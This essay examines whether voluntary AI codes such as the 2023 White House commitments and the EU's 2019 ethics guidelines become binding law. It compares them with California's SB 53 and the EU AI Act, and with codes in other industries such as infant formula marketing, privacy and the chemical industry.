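# Do Voluntary AI Codes Become Law, and Which Provisions Survive?

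## What separates a voluntary code from a law, and how does one become the other?

Governments, companies, professional bodies and international organisations have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s, and most of those rules are not legally binding. Some are lists of principles, such as the one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. Others are pledges by companies about how they will test, secure and release their products. Lawyers call these texts soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce directly, while hard law is the rules they can enforce. Legislatures began to pass hard law on AI in the 2020s, most prominently the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and parts of it closely resemble earlier voluntary texts. Writing a voluntary norm into binding law is usually called codification.

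Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to revise than a statute, and parties who would never accept a binding rule will often sign a guideline. The lawyer Marco Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, calls it a "living laboratory" where governments can try out transparency requirements or algorithmic audits before writing them into law. But a company that ignores a guideline risks little beyond its reputation. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics goes slightly further by requiring member states to report periodically on what they have done, though it sets no sanction for those that fail to act.

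Scholars disagree about whether AI ethics guidelines count as soft law. *Learning from the Ethics of AI* (Rochel, 2022) examined 41 guidelines and found that the answer depends on the theory of international law one starts from. On a strict view, only texts from states and international organisations qualify. Looser views also admit a text because of the process that produced it, the expertise of its writers, or its use as a standard in practice. A yes-or-no label is too coarse for tracing a single clause into a statute. It helps more to know how strongly the clause binds, how exact its wording is, and who can act when someone breaks it.

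### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes rules along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds someone, so that others can judge that person's conduct by legal rules and procedures. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it. The five scholars had treaties in mind, but their standard example of hard law is domestic: an act of Congress that sets a numerical limit on emissions of a pollutant, binds everyone in the country, and leaves interpretation to judges and enforcement to an agency.

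Each dimension varies by degree and independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the signatory states. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

A vaguely worded law can still be hard law if courts settle what it means. The Sherman Act, the founding statute of American competition law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and defines very little, yet Abbott and colleagues rank this kind of law close to the hardest because courts have spent more than a century filling in the meaning. Without courts, the people the rule is supposed to restrain would decide what it means. For this reason, Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision.

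The definition also deliberately leaves out compliance and strictness. If it included compliance, it would be impossible to ask whether turning a norm into law changes what anyone does. Strictness is separate because a non-binding declaration and a treaty can have identical content, and a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour, "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a limit of 55. A clause can therefore become harder law and less strict at the same time.

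### One promise, as a pledge and as a duty

Outside testing of a model before its release is one example. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first is "internal and external red-teaming", or deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to involve independent experts in this testing for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

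The promise imposes little obligation. The document's preamble repeatedly uses the word "duty", but the list is titled "Voluntary AI Commitments", and a presidential press document cannot make law for companies.

The text is a little better on precision. It specifies which models are in scope and lists subjects for testing: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination. It doesn't specify which experts count as independent, how much access they get and for how long, or what a company must do if the results are bad. The timing is also unclear, since the preamble places testing before public release, while the numbered commitment ties it only to "major public releases".

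The pledge delegates almost no authority. PBS News reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The closest they come to creating an institution is a promise to set up or join a forum for sharing standards, and Abbott and colleagues rank a forum for negotiation lowest on their delegation scale. Because the pledge is low on all three dimensions, it belongs in the bottom row of their table of legal forms, with the Group of 7 and the balance of power.

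In the 2023 text, the companies said they intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording doesn't require the regulations to impose equally strong duties, so a statute with weak rules on outside testing could end a stronger voluntary pledge.

A strict law could bar developers from releasing a model above a certain size until an accredited outside laboratory has run a listed set of tests, and let a regulator fine those who do. California came close to enacting a similar law in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers to assess risks and put safeguards in place, subject to third-party auditing, before release.

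California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including the use of third parties to assess risk. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary that includes "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could comply by truthfully reporting that no third-party evaluators were involved, provided its own framework had not promised to involve them.

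| | The 2023 pledge | A strict testing duty | California's 2025 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: companies volunteer | High: release without the test is unlawful | High for publishing and following a framework; outside testing is compulsory only if the framework promises it |
| Precision | Low to middling: subjects listed, method and consequences open | High: named tests, fixed moment, approved testers | High on what to publish, low on how to test |
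| Delegation | None, apart from an industry forum | High: a regulator and the courts | Fairly high: civil penalties for violations, but no public body sets the tests |

Both the strict duty and the Californian one are hard law, but only the strict one guarantees that someone outside the company examines the model. That guarantee can be missing even when a statute requires outside review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed in 2026, is similar to California's law but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. This is a real check, but it is not a test of the model before release.

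### The routes from code to law

The most direct way to turn a voluntary code into law is to copy it. In 1970, Congress instructed the new federal workplace regulator to adopt existing "national consensus standards", which industry bodies had written for voluntary use, as binding safety rules. The conditions of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes or adapts the rules for selected products, may also become permanent.

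A legislature can instead let each company decide what its policy says and require only that the company publish the policy and follow it. California does this for safety frameworks. Legislators then need not guess what good practice will look like in two years, but the regulated company writes its own standard. A developer that rewrites its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs nobody's approval, and the act does not prohibit a weaker version.

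Under co-regulation, the law sets broad duties and a code, often drafted with industry, supplies the detail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a separate Code of Practice explains how. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, according to the chairs' statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the chapter as something developers can rely on to comply with the Act. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, as summarised in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess their models, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or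 no qualified evaluator is available. California's act lacks this precision on outside testing, but the European requirement applies only to companies that choose to sign the code.

A safe harbour law leaves companies free to ignore a named code but protects those that follow it from liability. One example is Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, which bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as building a system to incite self-harm. The act names the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency. When the state's attorney general sues, a company has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's version for generative AI, or a comparable recognised framework, and discovered the violation itself through an internal review. This gives lawyers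 a reason to recommend the framework to firms in Texas, even though it remains voluntary.

A voluntary commitment can become enforceable without an AI statute. American consumer law has long banned deceptive business practices, so a regulator can act against a company that breaks a public promise, even a voluntary one. The Federal Trade Commission used this power in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on, but the commission alleged that it did so by default for many users. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from those users' photos. The obvious flaw in this route is that a company can avoid liability by promising nothing. California's act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and forbidding materially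 false or misleading statements about their compliance with it, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Voluntary codes can affect negligence cases because they help show what counts as reasonable care. A court deciding whether a defendant was careless will look at what careful people in the same trade do, and a code that most of the trade has signed is good evidence of that. The evidence is not conclusive, whether the defendant followed the code or breached it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the owner liable even though most tugs did not yet carry radios, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a developer could be held liable even if it had fully complied with an AI safety code. *Emerging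 Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues more generally that guidelines labelled as ethical can have considerable legal effects, and that the label then misleads the people who rely on it.

Governments can also make voluntary guidance binding through contracts. The US Defense Department writes NIST's nonbinding guidance on protecting sensitive information into its contracts, and suppliers that sign them must follow it. Lenders can do the same. Abbott and colleagues note that the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and on the treatment of indigenous peoples become legally binding once the bank incorporates them in a loan agreement. This route does not bind a developer that does not want the contract.

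Finally, a definition can spread without the principles it was attached to. The OECD included a definition of an AI system in its 2019 principles and revised it in November 2023, while EU negotiators were still settling the AI Act. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. The AI Act uses nearly the same wording, as does the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and larger. California's act defines an AI model in closely related terms, including the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". The definition may have spread so easily because it imposes no duties itself, although it determines whom the other duties apply to.

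### Five things that can happen to a clause

A provision that starts in a code can be kept, narrowed, turned into a disclosure duty, moved to non-binding text, or dropped.

A provision is kept if the law requires the conduct that the code called for, even if the wording changes completely. A regulator or court could then act against a company for failing to do what it had earlier only promised. The strict testing statute imagined above would keep the 2023 pledge.

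A provision is narrowed when a law requires the same conduct but covers fewer companies, products or kinds of harm. For example, the 2023 red-teaming pledge covered discrimination among other risks, so a statute that required outside testing only for weapons risks would narrow it.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report what it does, but not to meet any set standard. California's clause on third-party evaluators is the clearest example. Disclosure can still change behaviour, because companies would be embarrassed to report that they do nothing and could face a deception case if they reported falsely.

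Lawmakers can keep a provision in a legislative package but remove its force by moving it to non-binding text. In the EU, this is usually a recital, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and create no obligation by themselves. For example, a recital of the AI Act lists independent external testing of general-purpose models as one suitable method, while the binding article requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. Lawmakers can also put such a provision in a voluntary code under the law.

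A provision is dropped if the law leaves it out entirely. For example, the companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who found flaws in their systems, and SB 53 has no clause on this.

The categories can overlap. A clause may apply only to the largest companies and require only a report from them. The disclosure duty then matters more, because it changes what a company must do, not just which companies must do it. The categories also cover only what became of existing promises, so they leave out requirements that legislators added themselves, such as the Illinois audit.

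### How to tell that a clause came from a code

All of this assumes that the clause in the statute came from the voluntary text, which is harder to establish than it looks. Matching text is the most direct evidence. The Illinois act lists the same ten matters for a safety framework as California's, in the same order and almost the same words, including the odd phrase "multiple-tiered thresholds". Both acts define a catastrophe by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. Two legislatures would not arrive at that independently, and the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois act as substantially modelled on the laws of California and New York. Here one statute copied another, but the same comparison can be used to trace a clause to a voluntary code.

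Drafting records can show that a law drew on a voluntary code even where the wording has changed. The explanatory report on the Council of Europe's AI convention credits the OECD for the definition of an AI system. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged the earlier voluntary practice in the statute itself. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently, so reporting had to become mandatory. Evidence that the same institution had a role in both texts is weaker, though still useful. The European Commission appointed the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and the Commission later drafted the AI Act, so it plainly knew the guidelines. Pasqua traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental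 rights to those guidelines.

Without such a record, a resemblance between a code and a law proves much less, because norms about AI have rarely followed a single path. Engineers' associations, companies and campaigners wrote the early principles, national and EU lawmakers absorbed them, and international bodies mostly came late. In the textbook picture of international law, by contrast, states first agree on a rule by treaty and then adopt it at home. Legal scholars call the AI pattern norm diffusion. It is gradual and runs in several directions at once, and it is often hard to tell from the finished law where its contents came from. For instance, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained a duty to examine training data for bias. By then, the Montreal and Toronto declarations and texts from the engineers' association IEEE and several companies had all opposed bias or discrimination.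 Any or all of these could have been the source, or none, since a legislator who had read none of them might still have worried about biased data. The proposal also required a risk-management system for the whole life of a high-risk product, which had no counterpart in the ethics texts.

Voluntary codes can also borrow from laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for company safety policies from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws first on the EU's Code of Practice, and then on existing company policies and SB 53. A developer that adopted it would have a voluntary document that resembled a statute because the statute came first, so working out which text borrowed from the other depends as much on their dates as on their wording.

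In many cases, the evidence that a law drew on a voluntary code will remain inconclusive. The 2023 White House pledge committed companies to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. The framework California requires of companies must cover the security of "unreleased model weights". The distinctive phrase and the order of dates suggest a link. But the legislature credited the companies' own frameworks in its findings and did not mention the White House, so the clause most likely passed from the pledge into company policy and then into the statute. Along the way, a promise to invest in safeguards became a duty for companies to describe their practices and follow that description.

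## What became of voluntary codes in other industries?

The oldest AI codes are about ten years old, too recent to show where most of their provisions will end up. Some codes in other fields have had more time. Governments have been turning the 1981 code on marketing infant formula into national law for over forty years, and the privacy principles that an American committee proposed in 1973 have close counterparts in EU law. UN principles on business and human rights and an EU code on disinformation are newer, and both have become partly binding. The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, never became a statute.

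### One infant formula code in 194 countries

In the 1970s, critics accused Nestlé of discouraging mothers from breastfeeding, particularly in developing countries (Taipei Times, 2022). IBFAN, an international network of infant-feeding campaigners, reports in its *International Code of Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes* that in 1974 the World Health Assembly noted a general decline in breastfeeding. In 1981 the assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, adopted a code that bars companies from advertising formula to the public and from giving health workers presents to promote it. The code was only a recommendation, so each country had to decide whether to legislate.

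WHO, UNICEF and IBFAN check how much of the code each country has put into law. WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024) explains how they score each country out of 100. The range of products covered and limits on promotion to the public are worth up to 20 points each. Labelling and dealings with health workers are worth 15 each, and educational materials, promotion inside health facilities, and monitoring and enforcement are worth 10 each. A law with 75 points or more is "substantially aligned" with the code, and one with 50 to 74 is "moderately aligned". Voluntary agreements earn no points, so a country that relies on them counts as having no legal measures. Oddly, a law with no enforcement provisions could score 90.

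In March 2024, 146 of the 194 member states had some legal measure implementing the code, but only 33 were substantially aligned with it. Another 40 were moderately aligned. The remaining 73, many of them European countries under an EU directive that covers only part of the code, had a few provisions. The total has grown slowly, from 103 countries in 2011 to 135 in the 2016 count, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. Some of the later growth comes only from better record-keeping. The 2024 count, for example, added Singapore for food regulations that the previous count had missed. In the Western Pacific, ten of 28 countries still had no legal measure in February 2026, according to WHO Western Pacific's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026).

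Countries have been much readier to adopt some provisions than others.

| Provision in national law | Countries, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ban on promotional devices at points of sale | 115 |
| Ban on advertising | 89 |
| Ban on nutrition and health claims on labels | 68 |
| Clear coverage of milks for children up to 36 months | 38 |
| Full ban on gifts and incentives to health workers | 34 |
| Ban on informational or educational materials from industry | 28 |
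| Ban on industry sponsorship of health professionals' meetings | 22 |

Restrictions on what companies show the public have survived far better than restrictions on what they give to doctors. One likely reason is that anyone can spot an advertisement, while sponsored conferences are harder to police and benefit doctors, whom health ministries consult when they draft laws.

Enforcement is also patchy. Among countries with laws, 64% define sanctions, but only 18% specify how to determine and impose them, and only 24% set out procedures for monitoring. WHO and UNICEF conclude that companies often violate even the provisions that became law, without repercussions.

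Countries with substantially aligned laws report that 54% of infants are exclusively breastfed on average, compared with 24% in countries with no legal measures, according to *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), a page from PMNCH, a maternal and child health partnership hosted by WHO. This doesn't show that the laws caused the difference. Alignment is highest in Africa, the eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia, where formula may cost families more relative to their income, and governments that pass strict laws may also spend more on breastfeeding support. The latest edition of WHO's status report, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), also describes an association between stronger laws and breastfeeding.

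### Privacy principles that needed another continent

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a "Code of Fair Information Practice" for computerised records. Under the code, no organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to see what a record contains, learn how the organisation uses it, and correct it. They should also be able to prevent information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

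The committee wanted Congress to apply these rules to automated personal data systems in general, including those of private companies. Congress passed the Privacy Act the following year and applied it to federal agencies. The act also let an agency disclose records without consent for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which it had collected them, which gave agencies a lot of discretion. The principles became binding in the United States within about eighteen months, but in a much narrower form.

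The OECD adopted its own privacy guidelines in 1980, with eight principles that covered both government and business. They added limits on collection and a duty of accountability for whoever controls the data. The guidelines were not binding, but binding European rules with similar content followed: a Council of Europe treaty in 1981, an EU directive in 1995 and then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR has counterparts to all eight OECD principles and is stricter in places. For example, under the OECD guidelines an organisation should be accountable for following the principles, while the GDPR also requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. Fines for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

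This is the most complete survival of the five, but it is not a clean example of a voluntary code becoming law, because the OECD's negotiators were partly summarising existing laws. The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden had passed a national one in 1973. The negotiators also had a commercial reason to agree, because conflicting national rules threatened to obstruct data flows between countries. American companies that handle Europeans' data must follow the GDPR, but Congress regulated privacy at home mainly sector by sector, with separate laws on health records, credit reports and children's data.

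### Human rights duties, enacted and then cut

The UN's principles on business and human rights followed a failed attempt at something stronger. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. The UN then appointed the political scientist John Ruggie to find a way forward. He wrote a non-binding text that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 as the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

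The principles' main demand on companies is human rights due diligence. A company should identify the harm that it causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through its business relationships. It should then act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report on it. They apply to every company, whatever its size.

France was the first country to turn this into a general legal duty. Its 2017 vigilance law followed the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a garment factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people. The law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting those of their subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a vigilance plan that covers their own operations, their subsidiaries and their established suppliers.

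Parliament had also included fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out before the law took effect. It held that terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" were too imprecise to justify punishment, though this vague wording had made the principles easier to agree on. Courts can still order a company to improve its plan, as a Paris court did to the postal company La Poste in December 2023, and victims can sue for damages.

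The EU's due diligence directive shows that a provision can shrink at every stage, including after it becomes law. The Commission's 2022 proposal covered companies with more than 500 employees and €150 million in turnover, with lower thresholds in some high-risk sectors. The directive the EU adopted in 2024 covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In February 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing it to reduce costs for business, and in December negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also removed the common EU rule on civil liability and the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, and postponed the start to 2029.

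These cuts were agreed before any company had to comply with the directive, and anyone judging the outcome from the 2024 text would have overestimated how much of it would last. The core duty of due diligence survived, but only for a small fraction of the companies that the UN principles address.

### The disinformation code that gained legal weight

The EU began with a voluntary code on disinformation too. In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations promised to cut off advertising revenue to sites that spread disinformation, make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and help outside researchers. The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly and that it lacked common indicators for measuring progress. In 2022, companies and other organisations signed a stronger version with 44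 commitments.

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in the same year, made some of these promises binding on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry and give approved researchers access to data. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for failing to meet its duties on the advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

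Other promises, such as working with fact-checkers, remained only in the code. But in February 2025 the Commission recognised the code as an official code of conduct under the act, with effect from July. Signing remains voluntary, but independent auditors must now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed. According to a recital, regulators may also consider an unexplained refusal to join a code when deciding whether a platform has broken the act.

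This is a form of co-regulation, which gives platforms some reason to sign the code but also some reason to commit to less. Twitter left the code in May 2023, shortly before the act's main duties began to apply to it. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status. Companies had accepted those commitments when breaking them carried little risk, and at least one large signatory reconsidered once auditors were due to check compliance.

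### Responsible Care and the case of no sanctions

American chemical companies took the opposite course and tried to regulate themselves. Their trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the conduct of careless ones. The association also said it created the programme to avoid costly government intervention (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*).

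Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes set standards for procedures but none for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and a company could arguably satisfy it by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone under the programme.

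King and Lenox set out two predictions about such a scheme. It might work without penalties because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, would absorb new norms and would learn better methods from one another. Or it might attract polluters that wanted a respectable label and let members adopt the codes on paper without putting them into practice.

To find out which was right, they used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the emissions expected of a plant of its size and sector, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Lenox discussed the result in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), where a vice president of Responsible Care replied that the programme had taken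 the criticism seriously and changed significantly that year.

The comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. Firms with worse prospects for cutting pollution may have had more reason to want the label, in which case their slow progress is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but should not have affected its plants' pollution directly. They still found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

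Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents considerably less likely. Who bears the harm can explain why this result differs from the one for emissions. An explosion damages the company's own plant, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Emissions mostly harm other people, so a company has less reason to cut them unless someone makes it.

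Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some studies find voluntary pollution schemes quite effective, others find them ineffective and a few find them counterproductive. The positive findings they cite concern a US Environmental Protection Agency scheme that set numerical targets, whereas Responsible Care had neither numerical targets nor a public agency behind it.

Congress never enacted Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, but it legislated on some of the same subjects. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, like the programme's pollution code, prefers reducing waste at the source, then recycling it, then treating it. That ranking was already common in waste policy, so the act may not have taken it from the code. The act mainly required companies to disclose information. Plants that already reported toxic releases also had to report what they were doing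 to reduce them at the source. Federal rules on preventing chemical accidents followed in the 1990s and went much further, requiring hazard analyses and inspections. The industry's own programme also became stricter. From 2005 it required every participant to obtain independent third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at 1,460 facilities.

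### Do codes bring on law or ward it off?

The infant formula code called on governments to legislate, and most did so to some extent, whereas the chemical industry hoped its code would make legislation unnecessary. It is hard to tell from history alone whether a code led to a law or prevented one, because industries tend to write codes when a law already looks likely. If a law then follows, the code may have helped it along, delayed it, or made no difference.

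An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only whether the voluntary code exists. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran such experiments on voters, government officials and environmental activists (reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon). Learning that companies had adopted relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

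The most important finding here is that activists and officials reacted in the same way as voters, since people who follow an issue closely might be expected to see through a weak promise. But the experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, and legislatures also respond to lobbying, scandals and court rulings. A modest pledge may reduce demand for a statute without preventing one after a disaster. If the result carries over to AI, a pledge signed by all the leading developers would weaken support for binding rules more than one with conspicuous holdouts. This is relevant to voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord of 2026.

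Economic theory suggests a similar drawback. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how companies, activists and a regulator respond to one another over time. Companies can regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. This saves the state the expense of running a regulator, but it also causes delay. So a code can be good for the public if it secures most of what a law would have, and bad if it mainly delays the law.

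### The codes that nobody followed up

All five of these codes are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People study a voluntary code when it later becomes law, or when, like Responsible Care, it covers most of a large industry. Codes that lapsed are easier to miss. In 1997, for example, a group of American companies that sold personal information adopted principles to limit who could buy it. The group disbanded in 2001, and few people outside privacy law remember it. Around 2011, web browsers began to offer a "Do Not Track" signal that asked sites not to follow users across the internet. Most sites ignored it, and the working group writing the standard closed in 2019.

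Tracing today's laws back to their origins makes the share of voluntary codes that become law look much too high, because nearly every code found this way did become law. The same applies to single provisions, because a clause that became law is easier to trace than one that disappeared. Studying a code too early can have the opposite effect. No country had written the UN's due diligence principle into a general law for large companies until France did in 2017, so a 2016 study would have classed the principle as one that had stayed voluntary.

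A better method is to list the codes that existed at some date and follow all of them forward, including the failures. The infant formula reports come closest, because they count every WHO member state whether or not it has legislated. After 43 years, the infant formula code, which had the backing of a UN agency and an organised campaign, had produced substantially aligned laws in 17% of countries. That figure still leaves out codes that people have forgotten. Researchers had catalogued more than 80 sets of AI ethics principles by 2019, so AI codes could be followed in the same way.

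## Which of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines became binding?

The EU's ethics guidelines are the easiest AI code to trace into law, because the European Commission both commissioned them and proposed the law that followed. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented its final text in April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the text's seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI.

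Human agency and oversight means people should be able to make informed decisions about a system and keep it under control. Technical robustness and safety covers security, accuracy and a fallback plan. Privacy and data governance covers personal data and the quality of the data a system uses. Transparency means people can trace how a system reached a result, get an explanation of it, and know when they are dealing with a machine. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness means avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible to people with disabilities and involving the people they affect. Societal and environmental well-being extends to future generations and other living beings. Accountability means somebody answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

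The 2019 guidelines were voluntary and covered all AI systems. The AI Act of 2024 made versions of six of their seven requirements binding, though mostly for "high-risk" systems only. The seventh, societal and environmental well-being, was left largely to voluntary codes. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has yet had to comply with them.

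### From the guidelines to Articles 9 to 15

The guidelines came with a checklist that companies could use to assess their own systems. More than 350 organisations tested it in the second half of 2019, according to the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected several of the guidelines' requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The White Paper therefore proposed binding rules for high-risk AI.

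Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes white paper on AI* (2020) lists what these rules would cover: training data, record-keeping, information about the system, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Much of the later outcome was already visible in this list. Fairness had become mainly a question of whether the training data were broad and representative enough. Accountability remained mostly as checks to enforce the other rules, and well-being had no heading.

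The Commission's April 2021 proposal turned the guidelines' list of requirements into Articles 9 to 15. Its explanatory memorandum named the expert group's guidelines as the source, and Poe's *Going Beyond the Law or Back Again?* gives the same origin. The main requirement that did not come from the guidelines is the risk-management duty in Article 9.

The stop button went from a voluntary checklist item to a legal requirement. The 2019 checklist included the question of whether developers had provided "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation". The White Paper, in a passage quoted on the legal commentary site Mondaq, suggested an "ability to intervene in real time and deactivate" a system. Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that their overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

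The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, however. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or if it has a listed use, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring or policing. In 2021 the Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would qualify. Negotiators later exempted systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

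Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it professionally.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Where the AI Act carries it | Whom it binds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 (design), Article 26 (use) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Narrowed |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, supported by Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Narrowed |
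| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 (data quality); the GDPR still governs privacy | Providers of high-risk systems; under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data | Data quality narrowed; privacy already law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 (documentation, logs, instructions), Article 86 (explanations), Article 50 (chatbots and synthetic content) | Mostly providers and deployers of high-risk systems; Article 50 reaches further | Narrowed, but the duty to reveal that a user is dealing with a machine is largely kept |
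| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 (bias in data), Article 16 (accessibility), Article 95 (diverse teams, participation) | Providers of high-risk systems; nobody under Article 95 | Narrowed, with participation moved to voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95, Recital 27 | Nobody | Mostly moved to non-binding text |
| Accountability | Article 17 (quality management), Article 43 (conformity checks), Article 27 (impact assessment), Article 85 (complaints) | Providers of high-risk systems and some deployers | Narrowed |

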